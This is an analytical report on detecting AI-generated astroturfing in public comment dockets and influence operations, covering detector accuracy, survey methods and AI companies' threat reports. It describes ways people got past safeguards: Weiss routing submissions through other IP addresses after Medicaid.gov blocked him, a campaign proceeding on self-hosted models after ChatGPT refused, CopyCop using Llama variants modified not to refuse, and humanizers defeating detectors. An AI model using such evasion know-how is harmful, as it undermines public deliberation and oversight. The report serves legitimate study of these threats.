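With a language model, an operator can keep fake accounts from copying each other, so investigators have to rely more on similar meaning. But people who sincerely support the same cause also say similar things. In the digital twin, some ordinary channels picked up the campaign's invented stories and repeated them in their own words, and the detector flagged several of these channels as part of the campaign. If the same happened on a real platform, people deceived by a campaign could lose their accounts along with its operators.

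It is better to treat a cluster of accounts as a reason to investigate than as a verdict. The Weizenbaum Institute warns that network analysis can find coordination without proving an intent to manipulate. Meta's definition also requires evidence that the accounts are fake, which a platform can try to find in registration and connection records. An outside researcher can look for stolen photographs or contact the supposed owners, but this takes time, and owners who don't reply may just be busy.

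Evidence of coordination may not settle whether a campaign was astroturfing. The conservative influencers who attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act with the same typing errors could form a tight cluster in a co-action network, but all of those named were real people posting under their own names. An investigator would need their messages or bank records to find out whether anyone had paid them.

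## Checking whether comments to government are genuine

An agency that receives 20,000 comments on a proposed rule usually knows much less about the senders than a platform knows about its users. The agency has a name, the text and the time it arrived, and perhaps an email or postal address. Most people write only once, so staff usually have no earlier comments to compare. They can still check whether the text is duplicated, whether a machine wrote it, and whether the named person sent it.

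Duplicated or machine-written text doesn't prove fraud, and a forger can write an original letter by hand. In Nextgov's *Spamming democracy* (2023), Steven Balla, who co-wrote the consultants' study for ACUS, says people's real worry is "a massive amount of computer-generated information that's falsely attributed".

Even the number of comments can be wrong. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov asked anyone attaching a file how many people it represented, and added the answer to the public count. In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, Haddad and Marcum (2026) describe entering the maximum, 999,999, on a notice that had 310 comments. The next day the count was over a million. News outlets had been reporting 500,000 comments on a White House proposal to change federal grant rules, and the two analysts thought the true number was probably close to the 50,000 or so already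 posted. It was more than 164,000, over three times their estimate, according to their later article, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026).

### Repeated text

The best-known duplication test is Jeff Kao's analysis of the net neutrality docket, *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017). Kao compared more than 22 million comments and found that over 17 million were copies or close variants of others. According to Fortune, Kao thought many of these came from legitimate campaigns that gave real people a text to send.

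In one group of 1.3 million comments, every comment followed the same outline, but software had varied the wording with interchangeable phrases. For example, one comment said that "individual citizens" should be able to choose their "services", while another used "people like me" and "products".

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Max Weiss uses a sentence from this campaign to show how quickly the versions multiply. The sentence has eight slots with three possible phrases each, which gives 6,561 (3⁸) versions. Two such sentences would give 43 million, so a search for identical comments would find few matches. But if the campaign's software chose phrases at random, each phrase would still appear in the same position in about a third of the 1.3 million comments, or more than 400,000. Kao's software grouped comments with similar language,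 so it could find the template behind them.

Swapping phrases is hard to explain innocently. An honest campaign has little reason to disguise its form letter, and supporters who edit a letter themselves don't all choose from the same three options. Kao's more famous result, that over 99 per cent of the unique comments favoured keeping net neutrality, is weaker evidence of what the public thought, because it leaves out everyone who sent a form letter, and one side may have relied on form letters more.

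Agencies mostly use duplication tests to save reading time. One agency reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, according to the White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024). Outsiders also use the tests to judge whether a campaign is spontaneous, which is riskier. In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* (2026), Marcum and Haddad grouped near-identical comments on the grants proposal and found 210 form-letter campaigns, which made up 16 per cent of about 51,000 comments. Nearly nine in ten supportive comments came from a single form letter, but only one in eight opposing comments came from any form letter. They concluded that the opposition was "overwhelmingly grassroots rather than orchestrated".

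They may well be right, since thousands of scientists had an obvious reason to object. But Marcum and Haddad, who opposed the rule, also report that scientific societies had given their members custom platforms to help them write. If a platform helps each member word a letter differently, the comments will pass a duplication test, whether the help comes from a set of prompts or a language model. So although the test can show that the supporters' campaign used a template, it can't rule out an organiser behind the opponents' campaign.

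A language model defeats the test because it doesn't rely on a fixed set of phrases. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* predicts that more varied comments will strain the tools agencies use to group similar texts. Comparing meaning worked best in the Telegram experiment but is less useful here because all comments in a docket are about the same rule.

### Weiss's Medicaid experiment

Weiss showed in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, that AI-generated comments could get into a federal docket. Idaho had asked the federal government to let it impose work requirements on recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss took 18,896 comments on similar requests from other states, replaced the place names with Idaho ones, and used them to train the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

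The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082, kept the 1,001 that made the most sense, and had a program submit them over four days. Medicaid.gov blocked the program's internet address after 897 comments, so the program sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. The website accepted all 1,001, which made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 comments on the request. Weiss then told the agency about the comments, and it withdrew them.

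Weiss also recruited 108 people online, all of whom had passed a test with easier examples, to sort a sample of the comments into human and generated. They were right 49.6 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing. They judged 69 per cent of the generated comments and 67 per cent of the real ones to be human. One generated comment began "As a physician and health educator", and nobody identified it as generated. Many of them mistook real comments with typing errors or blunt wording for generated ones.

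The readers were not agency staff, and they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. Weiss had also discarded about half of the generated comments, which made the rest harder to recognise. But GPT-2 was far smaller than today's models, and Weiss put the cost of the whole submission at under $100.

A thousand false comments would dominate most dockets. Marcum and Paine (2026) counted 19.77 million published comments across 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*. The average is 317, but a few enormous dockets raise it, so a typical rule gets far fewer. Public attention goes to those enormous dockets, where a thousand false comments would hardly change the total.

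### What AI-text detectors measure

An AI-text detector scores how closely a passage resembles the AI-written examples the detector's makers have studied, and flags the passage if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors, including GPTZero, measure how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies. Pangram, another commercial detector, is a neural network trained on human and AI writing. Its makers repeatedly retrain it on human passages that resemble AI writing, so that it wrongly flags less human writing.

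Raising a detector's threshold for flagging text as AI-written lowers the false positive rate, the share of human passages it wrongly flags, but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an organisation first decide the highest false positive rate it will accept, for example one in 200, then choose the detector that misses the least AI text within that limit. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram could meet that limit without missing much more AI text.

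Researchers compared 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with AI versions of the same material. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of the human passages in every genre, from résumés to restaurant reviews. A free RoBERTa-based detector trained on GPT-2 output wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 per cent. An agency that buys or downloads a detector without checking its accuracy could therefore get either a useful tool or a very bad one.

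Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, ran a newer test with the versions available in June 2026. The test used passages of about 500 words that 99 published authors had written before 2022. Three AI models then wrote passages on similar subjects, either from a short instruction or by imitating an author's style after reading five samples.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, short instruction | AI passages missed, imitating an author |
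|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

These results are very good for catching careless users but less reassuring about an organised campaign, which could easily have a model imitate comments from an earlier docket. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed almost half of the scientific passages in which Google's Gemini imitated an author. Technical comments, which agencies take most seriously, may be closer to scientific writing than to blog posts.

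Zero errors in 495 passages also doesn't rule out a small false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of human passages would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 495 of them. Larger samples of web pages give some idea of the real rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages from a control period when machine-written text should have been very rare. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram, a free version, flagged 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of pages collected in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

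Accuracy also depends on the length and language of the text. In the Jabarian and Imas study, Pangram's false positive rate rose to as much as 2.5 per cent on passages under 50 words, and many comments are even shorter. One of the real comments in Weiss's survey was "Please NO restrictions", which leaves a detector almost no text to analyse. In other languages, Pangram 4 caught only 71 per cent of AI-written texts.

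Studies have found different results on how well detectors catch AI text rewritten by "humanizers", programs designed to evade them. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages that Jabarian and Imas ran through the humanizer StealthGPT. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a study of research abstracts, fewer than 4 per cent of the AI-written texts remained detectable after humanizing. The studies used different texts and methods, so the safest conclusion is that a detector's success against one humanizer doesn't predict its success against another.

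### What the errors mean in a docket

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments, and a machine wrote 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of machine-written text, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, flags 900 of the machine-written comments. It also flags 1 per cent of the 19,000 human comments, which is 190. So about one in six of the 1,090 flagged comments is a mistake, and the detector misses 100 machine-written ones.

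The proportion of mistakes depends heavily on how much machine-written text there is to find:

| Machine-written, out of 20,000 | False positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 190 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 19 | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 199 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 20 | 18% |

A false positive rate of 1 per cent is too high an estimate for the best commercial detectors on ordinary prose, and about right for a free one. An agency using the same detector would be mostly right about flagged comments in one docket and mostly wrong about them in another.

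An agency can estimate how many comments are machine-written more reliably than it can judge any single comment. In this example, the detector would flag 200 of 20,000 entirely human comments, and each machine-written comment in place of a human one adds 0.89 of a flag on average. If the detector raises *F* flags, the number of machine-written comments is therefore about (*F* − 200)/0.89, or 1,000 for 1,090 flags. This works only if the agency knows the detector's error rates for comments like the ones it receives, and a campaign that imitates real commenters would lower the 90 per cent detection rate.

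Cost is not much of an obstacle. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average fee at about 2.3 cents a passage, so checking 20,000 comments of mixed length would cost roughly $450.

The arithmetic so far counts every machine-written comment flagged as a success, but a real citizen may have used AI to write one. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 machine-written comments came from residents who asked a chatbot for help and submitted the result themselves, and only 200 were filed under false names. At the same error rates, the 1,090 flagged comments would include 180 under false names, 720 from residents who had help, and 190 from residents who wrote every word. An agency that rejected all of them would discard comments from 910 real people to remove 180 fakes. It would still have the 20 fakes that the detector missed, plus any written by a person.

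That split is invented, but real people do use AI this way. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56 per cent of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written, although the programme prohibited AI and applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used it. They were real people applying under their own names, with much more to lose than someone commenting on a rule.

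Detectors can also flag comments that people wrote themselves and used AI only to edit. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested human-written abstracts after AI had lightly edited them. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the edited versions and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent, although Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. A resident who asks a chatbot to correct a comment's grammar could easily have it flagged too. AI translation is another grey area, and *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes it from the detector's intended use.

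### How much machine-written text agencies receive

Published measurements cover very few dockets. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used Pangram to check all 144 comments in two recent FCC proceedings, on telephone networks and on satellite rules. Pangram classified 131 of them, or 91 per cent, as fully human and only two as fully AI-written. (The institute says that Claude wrote the post itself, from an economist's prompts.)

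The remaining 11 contained smaller amounts of apparent AI text. In one, from the satellite company Embratel, the opening sections on its legal position looked human-written, while later sections on technical reporting looked partly AI-written. The company's lawyers most likely used AI for the routine parts, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

These results provide little evidence about astroturfing. Most of the comments came from companies and trade associations, which had lawyers to write them, and neither proceeding attracted a mass comment campaign.

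The detector company Originality.ai reported a much higher figure for a 2025 Education Department docket on student aid. Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, writes that the company's software flagged 215 of 707 comments. Lambert is Originality.ai's marketing director, and the article ends by recommending the company's product.

The study left out the 417 of the docket's 1,124 comments that were under 100 words. This was sensible because detectors do badly on short texts, but the 30 per cent figure therefore applies only to longer comments. If people wrote all the short ones themselves, the AI-written share of the whole docket would be 19 per cent. False positives probably don't explain the result, because even at the 4 per cent error rate that Epoch AI found for Originality.ai, 707 human comments would produce only about 28 false flags.

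Lambert's claims about subject matter are less well supported. Lambert says that AI use was most concentrated in comments about eligibility, because 84 per cent of the flagged comments mentioned it, but doesn't report how many of the human comments did. If most people writing about student aid mention eligibility, the 84 per cent isn't evidence that AI use was concentrated there. The flagged comments were also longer, so they had more room to mention any subject.

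AI use in comments therefore seems to vary widely, from about 1 per cent of filings written fully by AI in two specialised proceedings to perhaps a fifth or more in a docket open to students, colleges and the public. Neither study checked whether the named people had sent the comments, so neither figure measures fraud.

### Who would lose from a filter

Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). In October, ACUS asked for views on how agencies process comments. Any filter against AI text would affect people who struggle to comment without help.

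In a survey experiment for *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had participants write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without. At every level of education, participants who used the model found writing easier, and reviewers separately rated the assisted comments higher. But the model did not improve participants' self-reported understanding of the policy, and education remained the strongest predictor of that understanding.

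The less educated participants did not improve more than others. Arsenault and Kreps argue that these participants could still benefit most, because the same improvement may make a weak comment good enough for officials to take seriously, while a strong comment already was. That is plausible, but it depends on how good a comment has to be, which the experiment did not measure.

If AI improves a comment without making its author better informed, a well-written comment is weaker evidence that the author understands the rule. Officials who used to rely on the quality of the writing would have to check the facts in it instead.

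A filter could affect groups unequally even if it never made a mistake. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than Americans. But in 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 69 per cent of international applicants and 39 per cent of Americans, because the international applicants used AI more. If commenters behave similarly, an accurate filter would remove many more comments from people writing in a second language. Applicants to a master's programme are not typical of the public, though, so the size of the gap could be very different.

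Leaving the judgement to staff would not avoid the problem. Admissions officers in the same study could recognise AI writing to some extent. Given one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written and one it classed as human, they would have rated the first as more likely to be AI-written about 70 per cent of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Officials might similarly give less weight to comments they suspect are AI-written, even without a formal policy.

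AI help has another problem that a filter would not fix. *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of 42.3 million comments on federal rules, includes a test in which researchers asked language models how a proposed rule should change. The models mostly made the points that government bodies and companies had made. They rarely made those of unions, advocacy groups or individuals, even when told to write as one of these commenters. Someone who types only "write a comment on this rule" may therefore send the industry's arguments under their own name, even with no astroturfer involved, though giving the chatbot a page of notes might help.

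### Asking the people named

The most direct way to check authorship is to contact people whose names are on the comments, show them the text, and ask whether they sent it. This method works equally well on form letters, chatbot drafts and handwritten notes.

Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People* (2017) describes two surveys that asked supposed commenters whether they had sent the net neutrality comments attributed to them. The *Wall Street Journal* contacted 2,757 of them, and 72 per cent said they had not posted the comment. Startup Policy Lab, a research group, emailed the text of the comments to a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who answered, 88 per cent of the supposed supporters of repeal denied sending the comment, compared with 4 per cent of the supposed opponents.

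The survey measured only how often real people's names had been misused. Most of the fake comments against repeal came from the student who had made up names, and the survey could not detect those because invented people could not reply. As a result, the contrast made it look as though almost all the fraud was on one side. An investigator can reduce this problem by recording undeliverable messages, checking whether the addresses exist, and reporting those results separately.

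Small samples give imprecise estimates. In the South Coast case, three of the five people who replied to the district, or 60 per cent, denied sending their emails, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. If the true share were 15 per cent, there would be about a one in 40 chance of three or more denials in five replies, and if it were 95 per cent, there would be about the same chance of three or fewer.

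Even that range assumes that the five people who replied were typical of all 172 the district contacted. The share of false emails among the 172 could be anywhere from under 2 per cent, if all 167 people who did not reply had sent the emails attributed to them, to almost 99 per cent, if none had.

People whose names were used without their knowledge may be angry and so more likely to reply. If they were three times as likely to reply as genuine senders, 60 per cent denials would mean that 33 per cent of the comments were fake. But people who have never heard of the air district might delete its message as spam. If genuine senders were three times as likely to reply, the true share of fakes would be 82 per cent. The five replies are not enough to tell which figure is closer.

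An agency would need about 385 replies from a random sample to estimate the share of comments that are genuine to within five percentage points, or about 97 to estimate it to within ten. The standard formula is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², where *p* is the expected share and *e* is the margin of error. The result is largest when *p* is 0.5, so these sample sizes are enough whatever the true share is. They hardly depend on the size of the docket unless it is small.

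At the South Coast reply rate, getting 385 replies would mean writing to more than 13,000 people, and the result would still describe only the 3 per cent who answer such messages. A better method would be to pick 400 people at random and try to reach each one by email, post, telephone and, if necessary, a visit. Suppose 360 eventually answered and 90 of them denied sending the comment. The share of false comments would then be between 22.5 per cent, if all 40 who never answered had sent theirs, and 32.5 per cent, if none had. Sampling error would widen that range to about 18 to 37 per cent, which would still be enough to show whether the problem was a few forgetful people or thousands of misused names. At an hour per person, the work would take one employee about ten weeks.

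The sample should also include people who commented on the same rule without using the suspected platform, because some people forget commenting and others may deny a letter they now regret. If 4 per cent of this comparison group denied their comments and 25 per cent of the suspected group did, forgetfulness could not easily explain the difference.

The wording of the question matters too, because some people will have agreed to support a cause without seeing the letter. An investigator should ask whether they saw this text and whether they agreed to send it under their name. The two answers would distinguish an invented endorsement from a careless one, which a single yes or no can't do. Requiring commenters to log in or prove their identity could catch some of these cases earlier, but it would make commenting harder for people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

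Random sampling can measure large-scale fraud but will often miss a few important forgeries. If 20 of the 20,000 comments came from invented nurses describing their wards, a sample of 400 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. An agency that intends to rely on a particular nurse's account should telephone that nurse, regardless of how genuine the rest of the docket looks.

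## What AI companies and outside investigators can see

Calling a supposed commenter can show whether that person sent a letter, but usually not who organised the campaign. If the organiser used a commercial language model, the company that runs it may have better evidence. A social media platform sees the finished post and the account that published it, while an AI company can also read the instructions used to generate the post and sometimes the plan for the whole campaign.

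### What operators type and upload

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom police in Argentina had arrested as an alleged cult leader. ChatGPT users in several countries wrote prompts in Russian or English to produce comments in Argentinian Spanish. One user, a for-hire operator in Pakistan, pasted the campaign's instructions into ChatGPT. Each fake account was to post 20 times a day, and the operator was to send daily progress updates. These instructions are direct evidence of coordination, unlike the use of a second language, which is innocent by itself. A platform would have had to infer the coordination from the posts.

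People also use chatbots for office work, so AI companies sometimes receive management documents. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) covers OpenAI's investigation of the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank. A group of Russian ChatGPT users had generated reports that discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire, so OpenAI concluded that the group probably controlled the think tank. Its Latin American staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians, so interviewing them would not have revealed who was in control.

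Some operators tell the model who they are. According to Anthropic, three Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude.

The person behind one account may also work for several clients. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed customers and discussed projects in Africa, with budgets of up to $600,000 a year. This kind of evidence identifies a contractor more easily than a client. Anthropic, for example, could not confirm who had commissioned the articles on the French advertising agency's fake news sites. Operators may exaggerate in their sales material. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the Rybar proposals.

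### From one account to a network

An AI company's investigation starts with a suspicious account, which the company finds itself or hears about from someone else. Seven of the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 came from its own detection systems and investigations. The other two came from tips. OpenAI's tip about a user who had returned after an earlier ban led to the case of the fake Kenyan tweets about electricity. A tip from researchers at the All Eyes on Wagner project led to a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic.

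Investigators then look for related accounts. The companies publish little about how they do this, probably because operators would read it. Shared account infrastructure is one obvious clue, but the people in the MEK-linked operation had none, and Anthropic connected them partly through the instructions they reused.

The next step is to search public websites for the generated text. In the Rybar case, the user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The shared prompt is far stronger evidence that the accounts are connected than similar wording would be. Investigators can also use the matched tweets to test roughly what gets attention. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, and the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

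Operators can edit the text to make matching harder, but many change very little. In the Rudnev campaign, someone published an article written by ChatGPT with only the long dashes removed.

Public information can then confirm or extend what the company found. Facebook sometimes shows which countries a page's managers are in, and several pages posing as Argentinian news outlets had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), AI-written promotional posts led investigators to the website of the "International Burke Institute", a self-described community of experts. They checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies. The site credited one article, on migration, to a professor of food science. OpenAI's models had not written the articles, so a search for AI-written text would have found the promotional posts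 but missed the copied articles, which were most of the deception.

Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses what it learns to improve its detection systems. It also often gives other companies identifying details, such as account names and web addresses. It cannot see what happens after a campaign goes live, so it depends on platforms and independent researchers to find out.

### The Breakout Scale

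OpenAI and Anthropic both use a scale by Ben Nimmo, who now leads OpenAI's investigations, to grade how far an operation spread. His paper, *The Breakout Scale*, sets out six categories based on evidence that anyone can observe soon after a post appears.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example, as the AI company rated it |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets about electricity tariffs |
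| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The French agency's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Rybar-linked posts |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its content | The Rudnev campaign |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | The Social Research Center |
| Six | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these operations |

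Brookings, which published the scale in 2020, presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour. That makes it practical, but a high rating is weak evidence of influence. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can only be measured against what would probably have happened without the operation, a comparison the scale doesn't include.

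The ratings can also be misleading in particular cases. The Rudnev campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but the campaign reached Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles. The Social Research Center's Category Five rating partly reflects fact-checks and official denials, according to Johnson. An official denial spreads a story, but hardly in the way its author wanted. Anthropic put the fake news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms. It found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them, so the operation seems closer to Category Two under Nimmo's definition.

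*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but works badly for those that build relationships or settle into a community. The MEK-linked operation, which impersonated a real activist to his own contacts, was rated only a Two.

The scale is an even worse fit for letters to officials. Two hundred forged emails to an air quality board might never appear on social media, so they would rank near the bottom. If they changed the board's vote, they would move up to Category Six, but an investigator would first have to show that the emails caused the change, the kind of judgment the scale was meant to avoid.

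### Models that no company monitors

An AI company can't see campaigns that use someone else's model. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. That request was the only reason OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal. The user's other reports showed that the wider programme ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers.

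The best-documented example of this is CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, a Russian network that makes fake news websites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identified at least 200 new sites and concluded that the network very likely wrote its articles with its own copies of Meta's Llama 3 that other developers had modified so they wouldn't refuse requests. Anyone can download such "open-weight" models and run them privately.

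Several pieces of evidence together make a strong case that CopyCop hosted its own models. A server linked to John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, had a login page for software that people use to chat with their own models. Dougan told French television that he ran his own models, and the footage showed a script for a program that does this. Some articles contained leftover text from a model, including a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. The exact version of the model is a guess. One of Recorded Future's two candidates is a version of Dolphin, the family of models that the fake conservative accounts on X switched to in 2024.

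Running its own models seems to have lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and several articles went online with the model's requests for clarification still in them. Those mistakes gave outsiders some of the evidence that an AI company would have had if CopyCop had used its models. Better open-weight models will probably make fewer such mistakes.

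Other operators have the same option. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that a platform run by GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, works with DeepSeek's R1 model. Operators can also divide the work between AI companies so that each sees only part of it. For example, a Russian user who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT also asked it for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini.

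### What the companies choose to publish

Nobody outside an AI company can read the prompts, so readers have to trust its account of them. Outsiders can check some of the company's other findings. For example, OpenAI published the hashtag that Linvill later used to find the Chinese accounts posting about data centres.

The companies also have a stake in some of these debates. OpenAI's president and Anthropic, for example, fund opposite sides in the dispute over AI laws. Each company might therefore be more eager to expose its opponents' campaigns than its allies'. There is no evidence that either has withheld a case for this reason, but outsiders would have no way of knowing if one had.

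There seems to be no published case of an AI company acting against a domestic lobbying campaign in the United States. The closest is the one in Kenya, but those tweets praised a decision the energy minister had already made, and Anthropic did not identify a client.

American lobbyists may not use chatbots in ways that break the rules, the companies may quietly ban those who do, or the companies may be unable to recognise the abuse. A consultant who asks for 500 differently worded letters against a heater rule might have 500 residents waiting to sign them, or only a list of names. The request would look the same in both cases, because any record of the residents' consent is kept elsewhere. Chinese operators using VPNs to pose as Americans are much easier to spot.

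### How outsiders trace a campaign

Independent investigators usually start with websites. On a single day in January 2025, someone registered 35 American-themed CopyCop sites, and Recorded Future found that they almost certainly shared a server. The server also hosted part of a fake fact-checking site called Truefact. Another part of Truefact was at a Russian internet address that also hosted older CopyCop sites and several of Dougan's personal projects, which led investigators from the new sites to him.

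A shared server is weak evidence that the same people run two sites, since a commercial host may put many unrelated customers on one machine. The evidence is stronger when the sites also share a registration date, a design and copied articles. Website code can reveal how an operation works as well as who runs it, as when the Acutus site exposed its editing screen. The redirecting links that Urban Legend's influencers posted identified the agency, but not the clients who paid it.

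Public filings are better evidence of funding, but they rarely show what a payment bought. Election filings named the donors to Leading the Future, and lobbying disclosures revealed Chevron's payment to the Bay Area Council.

Leaked documents can fill that gap. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that internal GoLaxy papers suggested the company was using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Investigators have to authenticate leaks carefully, because forgery is a common tactic in this field. One CopyCop story, for example, relied on an almost certainly fake letter on the Ukrainian president's letterhead.

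Governments can compel companies to hand over records. The Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm that used AI. Journalists and researchers lack this power, so they depend on public records, leaks and information the operators failed to hide.

These kinds of evidence answer different parts of the four grading questions:

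| Evidence | Was the sponsor hidden? | Were identities false? | Did a machine write the text? | Did AI agents carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and uploaded files | Sometimes; often only the contractor is visible | Often | Yes, if that company's model wrote it | Partly; people may have made other decisions elsewhere |
| A platform's connection records | Rarely; they indicate location more than funding | Often | No | Rarely |
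| Website code and hosting | Sometimes, by identifying the operator | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Redirecting links | Partly; they can identify an agency | No | No | No |
| Corporate, lobbying and election filings | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No |
| Leaked or subpoenaed records | Often | Often | Often | Only if they include software logs |

### Access to data since 2023

Outside investigators can see much less of what happens on social media than they could before 2023. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024, many of them using data that the platforms had shared. It then closed, and DiResta, who helped run it, blames political pressure. By early 2024, X had largely stopped exchanging information about influence networks with other companies. The observatory found 81 China-linked accounts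 still active on X that Meta had already identified.

The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, also lost its funding, and the administration dismantled it. Critics had accused the center of using researchers to censor Americans. DiResta replies that the center sent her team 15 relevant tips during the 2020 election, that 13 of them mentioned foreign state media, and that none included a request to remove anything. She is defending her own work, but the documents are public. In July 2026, Masnick reported in Techdirt that a lawsuit accusing disinformation researchers of censorship had ended in dismissal, and argued that it had suppressed their work while it was pending.

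Some researchers have learned to work with less data. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and Warren explained that they no longer needed to download millions of posts to track CopyCop's false stories on X. Commercial monitoring tools let them count how many posts mentioned Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and how many of those also contained a word such as "yacht" or "Cartier". Almost nobody had used those words together before the stories appeared, so the increase showed how far each story had spread. The method can't show which accounts are fake, and it would be much less useful for a campaign about electricity bills, because people were already discussing them in the same words.

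Other losses are harder to work around. DiResta (2026) points out in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that the lack of data made it harder to check the claim that strikes on Yandex's data centres had silenced Russian bots.

OpenAI has published threat reports since about 2024, and AI companies now share tips with each other. By September 2026, a State Department contractor was advertising for people to analyse foreign propaganda and map bot networks, much the same work the department had abandoned. But a new federal team for foreign propaganda would do little about a trade association that sends letters in the names of Californians.

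## Whether these campaigns change policy or opinion

An astroturf campaign can get officials to answer its messages without changing what they decide. It can also change public opinion, even if no official notices. A campaign that gets no replies and changes no minds can still do harm if it makes officials distrust genuine letters. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, but people often cite evidence of one as proof of another.

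### Replies from legislators

The best-known experiment on AI-written letters to officials measured only replies. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails about six issues to roughly 7,200 state legislators, according to their Brookings piece *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote half of the emails, taking both left-wing and right-wing positions. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the other half after training on the students' letters.

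| Issue | Reply rate for GPT-3's emails, compared with the students' |
|---|---|
| Gun control, health care | Virtually the same |
| Education | Higher, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | Lower, by about four percentage points |
| All six together | Lower, by about two percentage points |

Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the email was credible, because a busy office would not answer an email that was obviously machine-written. That is reasonable, but some offices may acknowledge everything they receive, and they would reply to AI-written and human-written emails at the same rate even if staff had noticed something odd. A reply also doesn't show that the legislator read the email or voted differently because of it.

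The experiment also had no genuine mail for comparison. The students could not have been constituents of all 7,200 legislators, so their emails, like GPT-3's, came from invented constituents. The results show that GPT-3 could forge letters almost as well as people could, but not whether legislators treat forged letters like real ones.

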